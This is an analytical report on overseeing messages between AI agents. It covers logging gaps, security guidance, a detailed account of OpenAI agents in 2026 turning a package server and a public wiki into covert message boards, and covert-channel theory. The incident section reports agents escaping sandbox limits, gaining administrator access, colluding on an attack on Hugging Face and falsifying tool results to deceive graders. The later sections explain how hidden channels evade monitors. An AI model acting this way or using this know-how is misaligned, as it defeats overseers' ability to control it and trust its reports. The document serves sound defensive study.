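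An operator can close much of this gap by having the harness save a copy of each mentioned file when an agent sends the message, and another when the recipient opens the file. Saving only a fingerprint of the contents (a short code that changes if the file changes) takes less space, but it would show only whether the two versions differ, not what they contained. The monitor could also read the file before releasing the message. These measures are easier to apply to files on the operator's own machines than to web pages, which can return different text to each visitor.

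### Joining the logs of several agents

In the file example, the message, the file write and the file read may be in three different agents' logs. An investigator needs all three logs, with the text still in them, to reconstruct what happened.

Claude Code can export its records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this export is off by default and omits prompts and tool arguments unless the operator also turns those on. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, reports that the event for a tool result includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how long it took, and that every event identifies the user and the session. With only the export enabled, an operator could therefore learn that a session called a send-message tool, but not what the message said or who it was sent to.

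Long messages can also be cut short in the exported records. SendMessage accepts about a million characters, but the option that exports the content of tool calls cuts it off at 60 KB by default, so a message near the maximum length would lose more than nine-tenths of its text. Operators can raise the export limit, if the system that stores the records accepts longer values, or save complete model requests to disk.

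Records can also go missing unnoticed. Anthropic notes in its developer guidance that if the collecting server is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent keeps running and the program drops the records without an error. A setting makes these failures visible, but it is off by default. Until an operator turns it on, a gap in the log is only weak evidence that the agents sent no messages.

Identifiers help with part of the work. Some of the exported records carry the identifier of the subagent or teammate that made a request to the model, and often that of the agent that started it. An investigator can use these to rebuild which agent started which, but not which wrote to which. OpenTelemetry also groups records into traces, each of which links everything that follows from one request. Claude Code sessions that a user runs interactively ignore any trace information from outside, so the migration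 agent and api-worker would each have their own traces. The investigator would then have to match the message by hand:

1. Find the SendMessage call in the migration agent's log and note the recipient's name, the text and the time.
2. Work out which session had that name at that time, since users can rename sessions and two sessions can sometimes share a name.
3. Search that session's transcript for the same text, allowing for the minutes that the message may have spent on hold.
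4. Read on from there to see what the session did next.

Event numbers can't be used to order events across the two logs, because each Claude Code process keeps its own count. The investigator has to rely on the clocks, which may disagree if the sessions ran on different machines. An operator could avoid most of this problem by having the harness give each message a unique identifier and write it into both logs, as A2A does for its tasks.

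### Messages that stay on one machine

Anthropic's servers don't deliver messages between sessions on the same machine, so only software on the user's machine can hold or refuse them. Local delivery protects the user's privacy and lets messaging work the same way when another company hosts the model.

The model provider may still handle the text. If Anthropic hosts the model that both agents run on, for example, its servers process the message once when the sender writes it and again when the recipient reads it, each time as a small part of a long conversation. A monitor there could search both conversations for harmful content, but it would have to match the text between them to learn that one agent had written to the other.

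Whoever runs the machine is therefore mainly responsible for watching these messages. A large company can set rules and collect logs centrally, but if the export is off, a single developer with four sessions on a laptop has only the one-line previews and the transcripts.

### Permission rules and the reader

Permission rules decide whether an agent may run a command, edit a file or reach a website. A message's harm depends on how its reader responds, which these rules don't assess. Suppose the migration agent falsely tells api-worker, "The tests for this table always fail, so leave them out of your report." Api-worker believes this and tells the user that all tests passed. No permission prompt appears, because both agents did only what they were already permitted to do.

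If the sender had asked api-worker to delete the old table, the user would probably have seen a permission prompt and could have refused. These prompts offer some protection against harmful actions requested in a message, but little against false statements and omissions. To catch those, a monitor has to read the message and compare it with the test results and the final report, which may be in different logs.

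### Guidance on logging messages between agents

Security bodies began to address traffic between agents in 2025. That December, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, listed insecure communication between agents among its ten main risks for agentic applications. Its announcement refers to forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents, and treats agents that conceal their actions or act on their own as a separate risk.

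OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that operators log communications between agents and look for requests outside normal behaviour. It also recommends logging all tool interactions in enough detail for a later investigation and protecting audit trails against tampering. The advice on tools and the advice on communication appear in separate playbooks, but both apply to the log entry for a SendMessage call. If one team looks after tools and another looks after communication, each may assume that the other is reading that entry. LatticeFlow AI's framework of controls includes permanent logs of all tool calls and continuous monitoring for unusual chains of them. This monitoring could detect a message from one agent followed by a file read by another, if it covers both agents.

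AWS lists a similar division, keeping security alerts separate from the logs of how agents coordinate, as a common mistake. An alert that an agent has called an unfamiliar service is much more useful to an investigator who can see that the agent had just received a message from another agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed sets of security controls for AI systems in August 2025. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the controls would cover single-agent and multi-agent systems and focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. That focus suits leaked or altered messages better than messages that arrive intact and persuade the receiving agent to misreport test results.

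OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development, defines records for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. It lists no separate record for a message between agents, so a SendMessage call would appear as a tool execution, just as a weather request would. OpenTelemetry's related *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional to record the content of a model's input, including tool arguments. An operator who runs agents from several vendors therefore has to keep a list of which tools send messages and turn on content recording for each one.

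## Agents that turned a package server and a wiki into message boards

In 2026, AI agents turned a package server inside OpenAI and a nearly abandoned German wiki into message boards. Most of the messages were in abbreviated but readable English. Several people saw some of them weeks before anyone treated the communication as a problem in itself.

### The first notes on the package server

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can use a computer but has little or no internet access. Agents often need to install software packages there, so OpenAI ran a server called Artifactory that held copies of public ones. Many sandboxes used the same credentials to reach it. The server also did not keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review led by METR,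 a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An agent could therefore see traces of what agents in other sandboxes had fetched.

OpenAI describes how the messages began in its technical report on the incident. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. While looking for another way to get them, it accidentally wrote a file to the package server. This file wasn't a message, because the agent hadn't written it for anyone. OpenAI's table of events puts the first file earlier, on April 20, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

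On May 12, an agent in another run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own requests. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credentials OpenAI had issued for fetching packages also let them read and write notes.

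When OpenAI later reviewed chains of thought from training, it found that agents often wrote to shared systems to store something for themselves or to test the system, rather than to send a message. Other agents found these notes and inferred that they were not the only agents there.

Anyone with access to the server's storage in May could have read these files. Telling who wrote them would have been harder, because agents with the same credentials would probably have appeared in the server's log as the same user. The agents' chains of thought were better evidence, but OpenAI then focused its monitoring of them on internal coding work, not on training and testing.

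### Three alerts about something else

Around May 26, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe how the team responded, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. They also recognised that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

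OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking skills, so the responders may have asked only whether the activity was part of one. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone asking why agents with separate tasks were writing to one another.

A week later, the agents' heavy use took the server down. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, and over July 5 and 6 it built a new one, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the functions the agents had misused. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. Either they had not heard what the responders learned on June 27, or they had not considered it important. They repaired a security fault, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

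The next alert, on July 19, was about unusual account activity on the package server. By then a second message board had been running for eleven days. The three alerts that led to investigations were about scanning, a failing server and account activity. The tens of thousands of messages did not themselves trigger any alerts.

### A board made of directory names

The new server started without the old messages, but on July 8 agents found another way to post them. An agent would create a directory on the server with the message as its name, and other agents would read it by listing the directories. According to METR, this took only the minimal permissions that agents needed to install packages. A monitor that read only the contents of files would have missed the messages.

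An agent started the main board to ask for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board from July 8 to 13. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A directory name can hold only a short text, so agents split their files into pieces. About a million of the board's 1.2 million entries were such pieces, so a monitor that judged each entry alone would have seen mostly meaningless strings. The readable messages began with the same two letters, which put them at the top of the listing, and often continued with a word such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER. About 25,000 were addressed to a particular agent.

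These labels resemble the performatives that designers of agent languages introduced in the 1990s, although here the agents came up with them on their own. They also name recipients, which is unusual for shared effects. Once METR knew where to look, it could sort most of the entries by type with simple text searches. OpenAI could have done the same in July, but only if its staff had thought to look for messages in directory names.

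Over the following days, agents set up personal mailboxes and rules for putting one another's actions on hold. On July 13, after one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, as AWS recommends for sanctioned messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

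The board influenced what agents did. On July 11, after one agent shared a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped their work and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In their chains of thought, agents often mentioned the board or a wish to help their peers. METR couldn't confirm the effect by rerunning agents without the messages, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

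In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. These agents saw no easy way to reach a human, though they could reach hundreds of other agents through the board. One reasoned that it had no way to report the matter outside.

The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who finds such a board therefore has to remove its contents as well as stop the agents writing to it.

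### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's evaluations no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from among them. Task for task, the difference is even larger:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A task that no model had solved was thus about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that at least one model had solved.

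An unsolved task may still be possible. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved in the intended way. If the estimate is right, models must have reached the correct answers to some of the 700 "solved" tasks by other means.

The figure of 47 also combines two influences. An agent with an impossible task has a motive to look for help, but it also keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The data don't show how much each influence contributed. Both are reasons for a monitor with limited time to focus on what long-stuck agents write to shared services.

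### Whether the habit came from the official tool

OpenAI trains its most capable models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent start a few helpers, give them work and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes this training led to the improvised message boards, because the models learned that collaborating was useful and then found other ways to do it when they didn't have the tool. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents used improvised channels with the tool switched off, and it reports that training then reinforced the behaviour.

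There is only thin evidence for OpenAI's claim that giving agents a sanctioned channel can make them more inclined to improvise others. OpenAI measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as passing on data the agent should not have shared, rose sharply. The rise fits the claim that training reinforced the behaviour, but the flat overall rate fits it less well, since a habit that earns rewards should normally become more common. Neither trend shows where the habit came from. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they had the messaging tool, and it reports no such comparison.

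A simpler explanation is that the main model, which was trained while the first message board existed, may have learned directly that notes on the package server help with tasks. If so, it kept what it had learned from the old notes even after the new server removed them in July. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching tools they were not meant to use, which would encourage the same behaviour even if the agents learned nothing about collaboration. All three influences may have contributed.

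METR could not settle the question because its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It does mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. OpenAI's particular tool can't explain those cases, although those agents may have had similar training.

### Falsified transcripts

METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts it evaluated, or about 7%. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements seem to conflict, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR found the false results.

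Both can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the harness had written it. The logs would then accurately record what the tools returned, even though some of the returned text was false. METR found many false results but no agent that succeeded in rewriting an earlier entry.

The statements can't both be true if OpenAI means that its monitors saw a correct account of every action, and if those monitors read the same transcripts as METR. But the monitors may use a separate record, and OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it observed, which may not include all of METR's 96 transcripts. Intact logs would best fit both reports, but neither organisation has confirmed that the logs were intact.

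All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. But it warns that it might have missed more careful falsification, and its automated search did miss at least one case.

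A transcript is therefore weaker evidence for reconstructing messages when the agent can interfere with its own tools. METR could also check the board's storage. It took 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. The stored record may also be unreliable, because agents had gained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed.

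### The limits of the two reports

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The history of the first board in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in how that history is told, although its admission about June 27 is more credible because it is embarrassing.

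Most of the transcripts came from a search for the main board's location on the server, so agents that communicated only by other routes could be missing. METR knows of such routes on both the package server and outside services, and believes they carried a small minority of the messages. But it looked for these routes mainly in the transcripts of agents that had also used the main board.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They didn't have time to read all of the more than 1,000 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so they had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR caught several errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

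Critics also question the review's independence. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they investigate. METR acknowledges that some of its editing decisions took into account how the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

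### The German wiki

Independent researchers outside OpenAI found the second case. Techzine, citing Reuters, reports that they were looking into unauthorised agent behaviour in late August when they came across DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Anyone could edit it, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers, members of a group called the Nightingale collective, count about 18,000 posts by agents under more than 3,700 self-given names. Early news reports gave a lower figure, more than 15,000 edits. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

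The investigators think the agents were doing a timed research task, usually with five questions. An agent had many minutes for the first question but often only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so shared answers were useful. The agents were meant only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it through their read access. A monitor that classified their tool calls by each tool's purpose would probably have counted the posts as reading.

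The dates in this table come mainly from Willison's summary of the investigators' report, and the moderator's side from Business Today (2026).

| Date | What was visible | Who could see it | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 11 | Test edits on another wiki | Anyone who opened the page | No known response |
| May 24 | Lists of links on DseWiki | Any visitor | No known response |
| June 2 | More pages of links | DseWiki's moderator | As spam, to delete |
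| June 16–22 | About 13,000 edits, with questions, answers and tips | The moderator and any visitor | The moderator went on deleting pages by hand |
| June 21–22 | The same pages | OpenAI employees, according to the investigators | The edits stopped, probably because OpenAI stepped in |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits on another topic | Any visitor | No known response |
| Late August | The stored page histories | The investigators | As collusion between agents |

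The moderator had good reason to suspect spam, which typically involves large numbers of links from unknown accounts and is usually dealt with by deleting them. About half of the account names referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The moderator spent a few minutes or more every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, and the agents responded by making backup copies. Someone who read the pages together could have seen agents asking and answering questions, but a volunteer clearing up spam had no reason to do that.

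OpenAI could see much more, because it had the agents' transcripts. If the investigators are right about the visits of June 21, people at OpenAI knew six days before the package server alert that agents were writing to one another on a public website. The responders on June 27 may not have known about the wiki. If they had, they could have recognised the same behaviour in a second place, and they would have had a stronger reason to stop the run.

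### Who ran the wiki agents

The investigators' first evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. Besides the account names, they found that 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from an address that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-reading tool. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on June 21, and the edits stopped a day later. Each of these facts has other possible explanations, but together they make a strong case.

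OpenAI then confirmed in a statement on September 5 that the agents were its own. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement, which refers to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". The numbers and the description of the task still come only from the investigators.

In the same statement, OpenAI explained that it had considered the wiki similar to cases it had already described of misalignment, where a model fails to follow human intentions. It had usually treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in its publications about new models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI officials had also held the news back for weeks while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan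 notes that OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the wiki. On September 16, OpenAI followed its statement with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

The investigators have only what the agents posted and some records of visits to the site. They don't have the agents' instructions, chains of thought or tool calls, and they can't tell whether the task was part of training or a test. Some deleted pages are lost because the wiki didn't store very short edits. The investigators also can't easily show that a post changed what its readers did. One agent posted a tip for getting around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that the tip had worked, but the only evidence is the second agent's own report. The investigators believe that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging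 Face.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had found several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had exchanged messages. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. The volunteers can read the posts, but for most of the new sites they don't know which company ran the agents.

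## How many routes a set of tools opens, and how much they can carry

The package server and the wiki became message boards because agents could change something there that other agents could see. Operators can look for such places in advance by working out what each tool changes and what it reveals. Computer security researchers worried about programs leaking data developed methods for this in the 1970s and 1980s, along with ways to measure how much information each route can carry.

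### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The service must read the data to do its work, and the customer wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls this the confinement problem. The customer can tell from wrong results that the service has done its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

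The service might save the data in a file that its owner can open, or send a message to another program that the owner controls. The customer's system can block both routes. But the owner also needs a copy of the bill, and the service can hide data in the amount. If any price from $10.00 to $10.99 would look normal, the service can use the cents to pass on a number from 0 to 99, such as a patient's age. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form can cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it takes stronger measures.

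One such measure, which he calls masking, is to let the customer decide everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, as a supplier does with a purchase order. The owner can still learn something from a refusal. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a software company's proposal for filtering what agents send out, Metere (2026) concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

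Lampson also considers forbidding the service to call any other program, but finds this impractical. His looser rule lets the service call programs the customer trusts, and requires any others it calls to be confined in the same way as the service. Agents need a similar rule. If an operator wants to keep the migration agent's data from api-worker, separating those two isn't enough, because a third agent that shares a folder with each of them could pass the data on.

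Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking the known ones can also take a lot of resources, so he suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should limit the channels' capacity instead.

### Storage and timing channels

A decade later, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* offered a systematic way to search for channels. It divides them into two types. In a storage channel, the sender changes a data item, and the receiver detects and interprets the new value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver, who interprets the delay. An agent can use a file name as a storage channel. If one agent installs many packages at once and another notices that the server has slowed down, they have a timing channel.

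A storage channel needs four things:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make that attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to start communicating and keep events in the right order. This can be another channel with a lower capacity.

For a timing channel, both sides also need a clock, and the sender must be able to alter the receiver's response time.

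An operator can check the first three conditions from a system's documentation and code. For the fourth, Kemmerer expects the analyst to use imagination to find a scenario in which the channel would work. With conventional programs, someone usually has to build both ends of the channel in advance. Language models make the condition easier to meet, because an agent that lists a directory can understand a note in plain English without prior arrangement.

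### A matrix for five tools

Kemmerer's search uses a table, the shared resource matrix. Each row is an attribute of a resource that more than one process can use, and each column is an operation. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. One resource can need several rows because, for example, one process may be able to see a file's size while another can see only whether it is locked.

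Suppose the migration agent and api-worker each have five tools. The two agents share a project folder, a disk, a package server that keeps copies of the packages it downloads, and a web cache that keeps copies of pages. Each install or fetch reports whether a copy was already there.

| Shared attribute | Install package | Write file | List directory | Fetch page | Send message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
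| Which packages the server holds | R, M | | | | |
| File names in the project folder | | M | R | | |
| File sizes and saving times | | M | R | | |
| File contents | | M | | | |
| Free space on the disk | R, M | R, M | | | |
| Which pages the web cache holds | | | | R, M | |
| Text of pages on outside sites | | | | R, M | |
| Response time of the package server | R, M | | | | |
| The recipient's inbox | | | | | R, M |

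Installing a package and writing a file are marked as both revealing and changing free disk space because they use up space and fail when none is left. Fetching a page has an M for outside sites because some sites change their text in response to an ordinary page request. The R for the inbox represents delivery by the harness, which gives the recipient the text without the recipient making a tool call.

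Both agents have all five tools, so any row with both an M and an R is a possible channel. Eight of the nine rows have both, although the operator intended only the inbox for messages. The exception is file contents, because none of the five tools reads a file. Adding a read-file tool would make file contents a possible channel too, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands would put both marks in nearly every row.

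Kemmerer adds a step for indirect routes. In this table, listing a directory reveals file names, and writing a file changes those names only if the disk has free space. A reader who notices a missing file can therefore infer that the disk was full, so the analyst should add an R for free space under "List directory". Agents create more indirect routes because a model's context combines everything the agent has read, so what it learns through one tool can affect what it does with any other.

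Kemmerer's method also ignores any channel between processes that are allowed to communicate directly. An operator overseeing agents can't ignore these channels, because the monitor may be reading only the agents' messages.

The matrix is only as accurate as the marks an analyst enters in it. Kemmerer claims the method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel, but doesn't guarantee that they have. He recommends repeating the analysis on the finished code, because an English description can't reveal everything. At OpenAI, the permissions needed to install packages also let agents create directories on the server. An analyst who filled in the matrix from the tool's name alone would have missed that.

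### What separation removes, and what it costs

The operator can remove marks by giving agents fewer things to share.

| Change | Marks that disappear | Work that it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials, each opening only one agent's folder | Each agent's marks for the other's file names, sizes, saving times and contents | Issuing and withdrawing credentials for every agent, then merging the agents' work |
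| Separate package and web caches | Each agent's marks for what the other's caches hold | Repeated downloads, more storage and slower first installs |
| Read-only access to the project folder | The M's for file names, sizes, saving times and contents | Giving agents another place for their results and copying the results over |
| Read-only access to the package server | The M for which packages the server holds | Choosing and loading packages in advance, while agents wait for missing ones |

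New credentials don't remove any marks unless the server uses them to separate the agents. They still help investigators, who can then see in the log which agent did what.

With separate folders and caches, four of the eight possible channels remain. The operator can close the free-space channel by reserving a fixed amount of disk for each agent. Outside sites are harder to deal with because agents that can reach the live web may find a page that responds to their requests, and giving them saved copies instead rules out any task that needs current information. The inbox remains by design, and a monitor can read it.

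The package server's response time also remains a channel if both caches run on the same machine. Metere notes that a random delay before each message reduces a timing channel's capacity only in proportion to the delay the operator will tolerate. Sending at a constant rate closes the channel, but messages then have to wait their turn, and the system has to send filler when there are none. To hide one agent's activity from another, a package server would likewise have to answer every request at the pace of its busiest periods, or reserve a fixed share of its capacity for each agent.

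Complete separation would also prevent the two agents from working together on one project, since api-worker has to learn somehow that the new column exists. A merging program that copies finished work from one folder to the other creates a new route between the agents, but the operator controls this route and can check everything that passes through it.

### How much a choice can carry

Suppose that the migration agent has to save a file, and that 16 names would look equally plausible. If the agents have agreed on a meaning for each name, the choice carries

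log₂ 16 = 4 bits,

because four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 16 items. Over 500 calls, this comes to 500 × 4 = 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of plain text. If the operator allows only five such calls, 20 bits remain, which isn't enough for three characters.

These figures assume that the task never dictates the name and that api-worker sees every name in the right order. In practice, some names are more usual than others, and an agent that wants to look normal has to keep to the usual frequencies. The information in a choice is then its entropy,

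H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each option. If one name normally appears half the time and the other 15 share the rest equally, the choice carries about 2.95 bits instead of 4, and 500 calls carry about 1,480.

Noise further reduces how much a route can carry. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines what gets through as H(X) − H(X | Y), the information in the sender's choice X minus the uncertainty left after the receiver sees Y. Capacity is the highest value the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each option. If the sender picks from the 16 names with equal probability and the harness deletes the name from a random half of the calls before api-worker sees it, capacity falls from 4 bits per call to 2.

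All of this applies to an agent that hides its message, but one that doesn't can write the text directly in a file name. Many file systems allow names of up to 255 bytes, or 2,040 bits, so a single openly written name can carry about as much as 500 hidden choices. A limit of five calls therefore achieves little unless the operator also restricts what each call may contain.

A limit on each agent doesn't keep a group's total small either. With 20 bits each, the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board could together have posted 24,000 bits, or about 3,000 characters. Metere proposes giving each destination its own budget of bits, which refills at a set rate. The monitor estimates how many bits each outgoing message could hide, deducts them from the budget, and delays or cancels suspicious messages when the budget is empty. This would cover many agents writing to one place, if the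 monitor checks every write and its estimates are about right.

### Short messages and the cost of noise

A low capacity can also be misleading because capacity is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that sends one bit per use, with each use taking twice as long as the last. The first bit takes one clock tick, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The channel's capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero over time, but it still delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

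They therefore recommend adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, over what period and how accurately. A hospital might decide, for example, that ten accurate bits about a patient are too many, whether they take a second or a week to arrive.

Their other example shows what it can cost to add noise. In a certain type of secure database, an update succeeds only if every user approves it, so one user can signal to another by approving or vetoing. The system can drown out this signal with random vetoes, but those also obstruct honest users. With 15 users, Moskowitz and Kang's model gives these results:

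| Chance that each user vetoes at random | Capacity of the hidden signal, in bits per attempt | Attempts an honest user needs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | about 0.15 | about 5 |
| 30% | about 0.005 | about 211 |

Few operators would accept a system that needs 211 attempts to send an ordinary update. But at a 10% veto rate, a patient sender can still pass on a single bit in a few attempts.

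### The argument from strategic confinement

The calculations so far treat all bits as equally important. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this is a mistake when the sender and receiver can reason about each other. He returns to Lampson's customer, service and owner, and his argument has four premises:

1. The customer can't remove the channel. She can check that the bill looks plausible but not that it is exactly right, so her only guarantee is a limit on how many bits leak.
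2. The service and the owner are strategic. Each reasons about what the other will do, and their common knowledge of the world gives them similar expectations about which options stand out.
3. The data contain a short and very damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and both sides know that this fact matters most.
4. The service therefore doesn't have to state which fact it is sending. It sends only the answer, which may take a single bit.

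Limiting how much information can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary program leaks parts of a record regardless of how damaging they are, so a small leak will probably do little harm. But a strategic agent can choose to leak the most damaging fact, even if that is all the limit allows.

Schroeder de Witt argues that language-model agents fit this description. Nobody can completely specify a trained agent's behaviour, so nobody can certify that it won't use a channel. Training can also settle on any of many equally effective conventions, and an outsider can't generally predict which. He expects the problem to grow with capability, because more capable monitors mainly get better at finding and narrowing channels, while more capable agents get better at using whatever capacity is left.

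Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression with a shared codebook, which information theory has always allowed for. He doesn't think that objection addresses his concern, which is that agents choose what to keep according to the harm it will do.

### When a limit on leakage still limits harm

Schroeder de Witt doesn't claim that capacity limits are useless. He argues that they still support a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

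- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough expectations to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact available to them.

The third condition is the easiest to calculate, and earlier work makes it more precise. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, measure a secret's exposure by the gain that an adversary can expect from its best guess. They cite a result called the Miracle Theorem, which limits how far a channel can multiply this gain, whatever the adversary wants to know. If a channel can deliver at most 2ᵏ different outputs, then

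gain after the leak ≤ 2ᵏ × gain before it.

Twenty bits can therefore multiply the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by at most about a million. How much this matters depends on what the chance was before the leak.

| Secret | Chance of guessing it before | After 1 bit, at most | After 20 bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact with even odds | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of a million customers is under investigation | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 |
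| A random 128-bit encryption key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ |

A 20-bit limit protects the key very well but does not protect the other two secrets. With 500 calls carrying four bits each, however, the same agent could send the whole key 15 times.

Alvim and colleagues warn against looking only at how many times larger the chance of a correct guess has become. In their example, 1,000 users have random 10-bit passwords, and a program reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing all the passwords and the chance of guessing some user's password both become 1,024 times larger, but the first stays negligible while the second rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. They suggest also looking at the difference between the chance before and after.

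Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this field already measures leaks by their value to an adversary. The difference he sees is that the analyst fixes that value in the earlier models, whereas strategic agents can pick whichever fact does the most damage. But the Miracle Theorem holds for every choice of value, including the agents' own, so an operator can still use it. The operator has to apply it to the length of the shortest damaging fact an agent knows, not to the size of the whole record.

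### How much agents expect of one another

The second premise depends on agents sharing expectations, and researchers have tested directly whether they do. When people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if their numbers match, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Such options are called focal points, or Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models 28 multiple-choice questions of this kind, taken from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times and shuffled the order of the answers.

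They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If six of ten players choose one answer and the other four choose another, for example, this chance is

(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) ≈ 47%.

When Aharon and colleagues asked seven open models to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They had trouble when the obvious answer depended on culture, but telling them to choose the most culturally relevant answer raised them to the human level or above. Models from the same family also matched one another more often than a mixed group did, which matters because operators often run many copies of one model.

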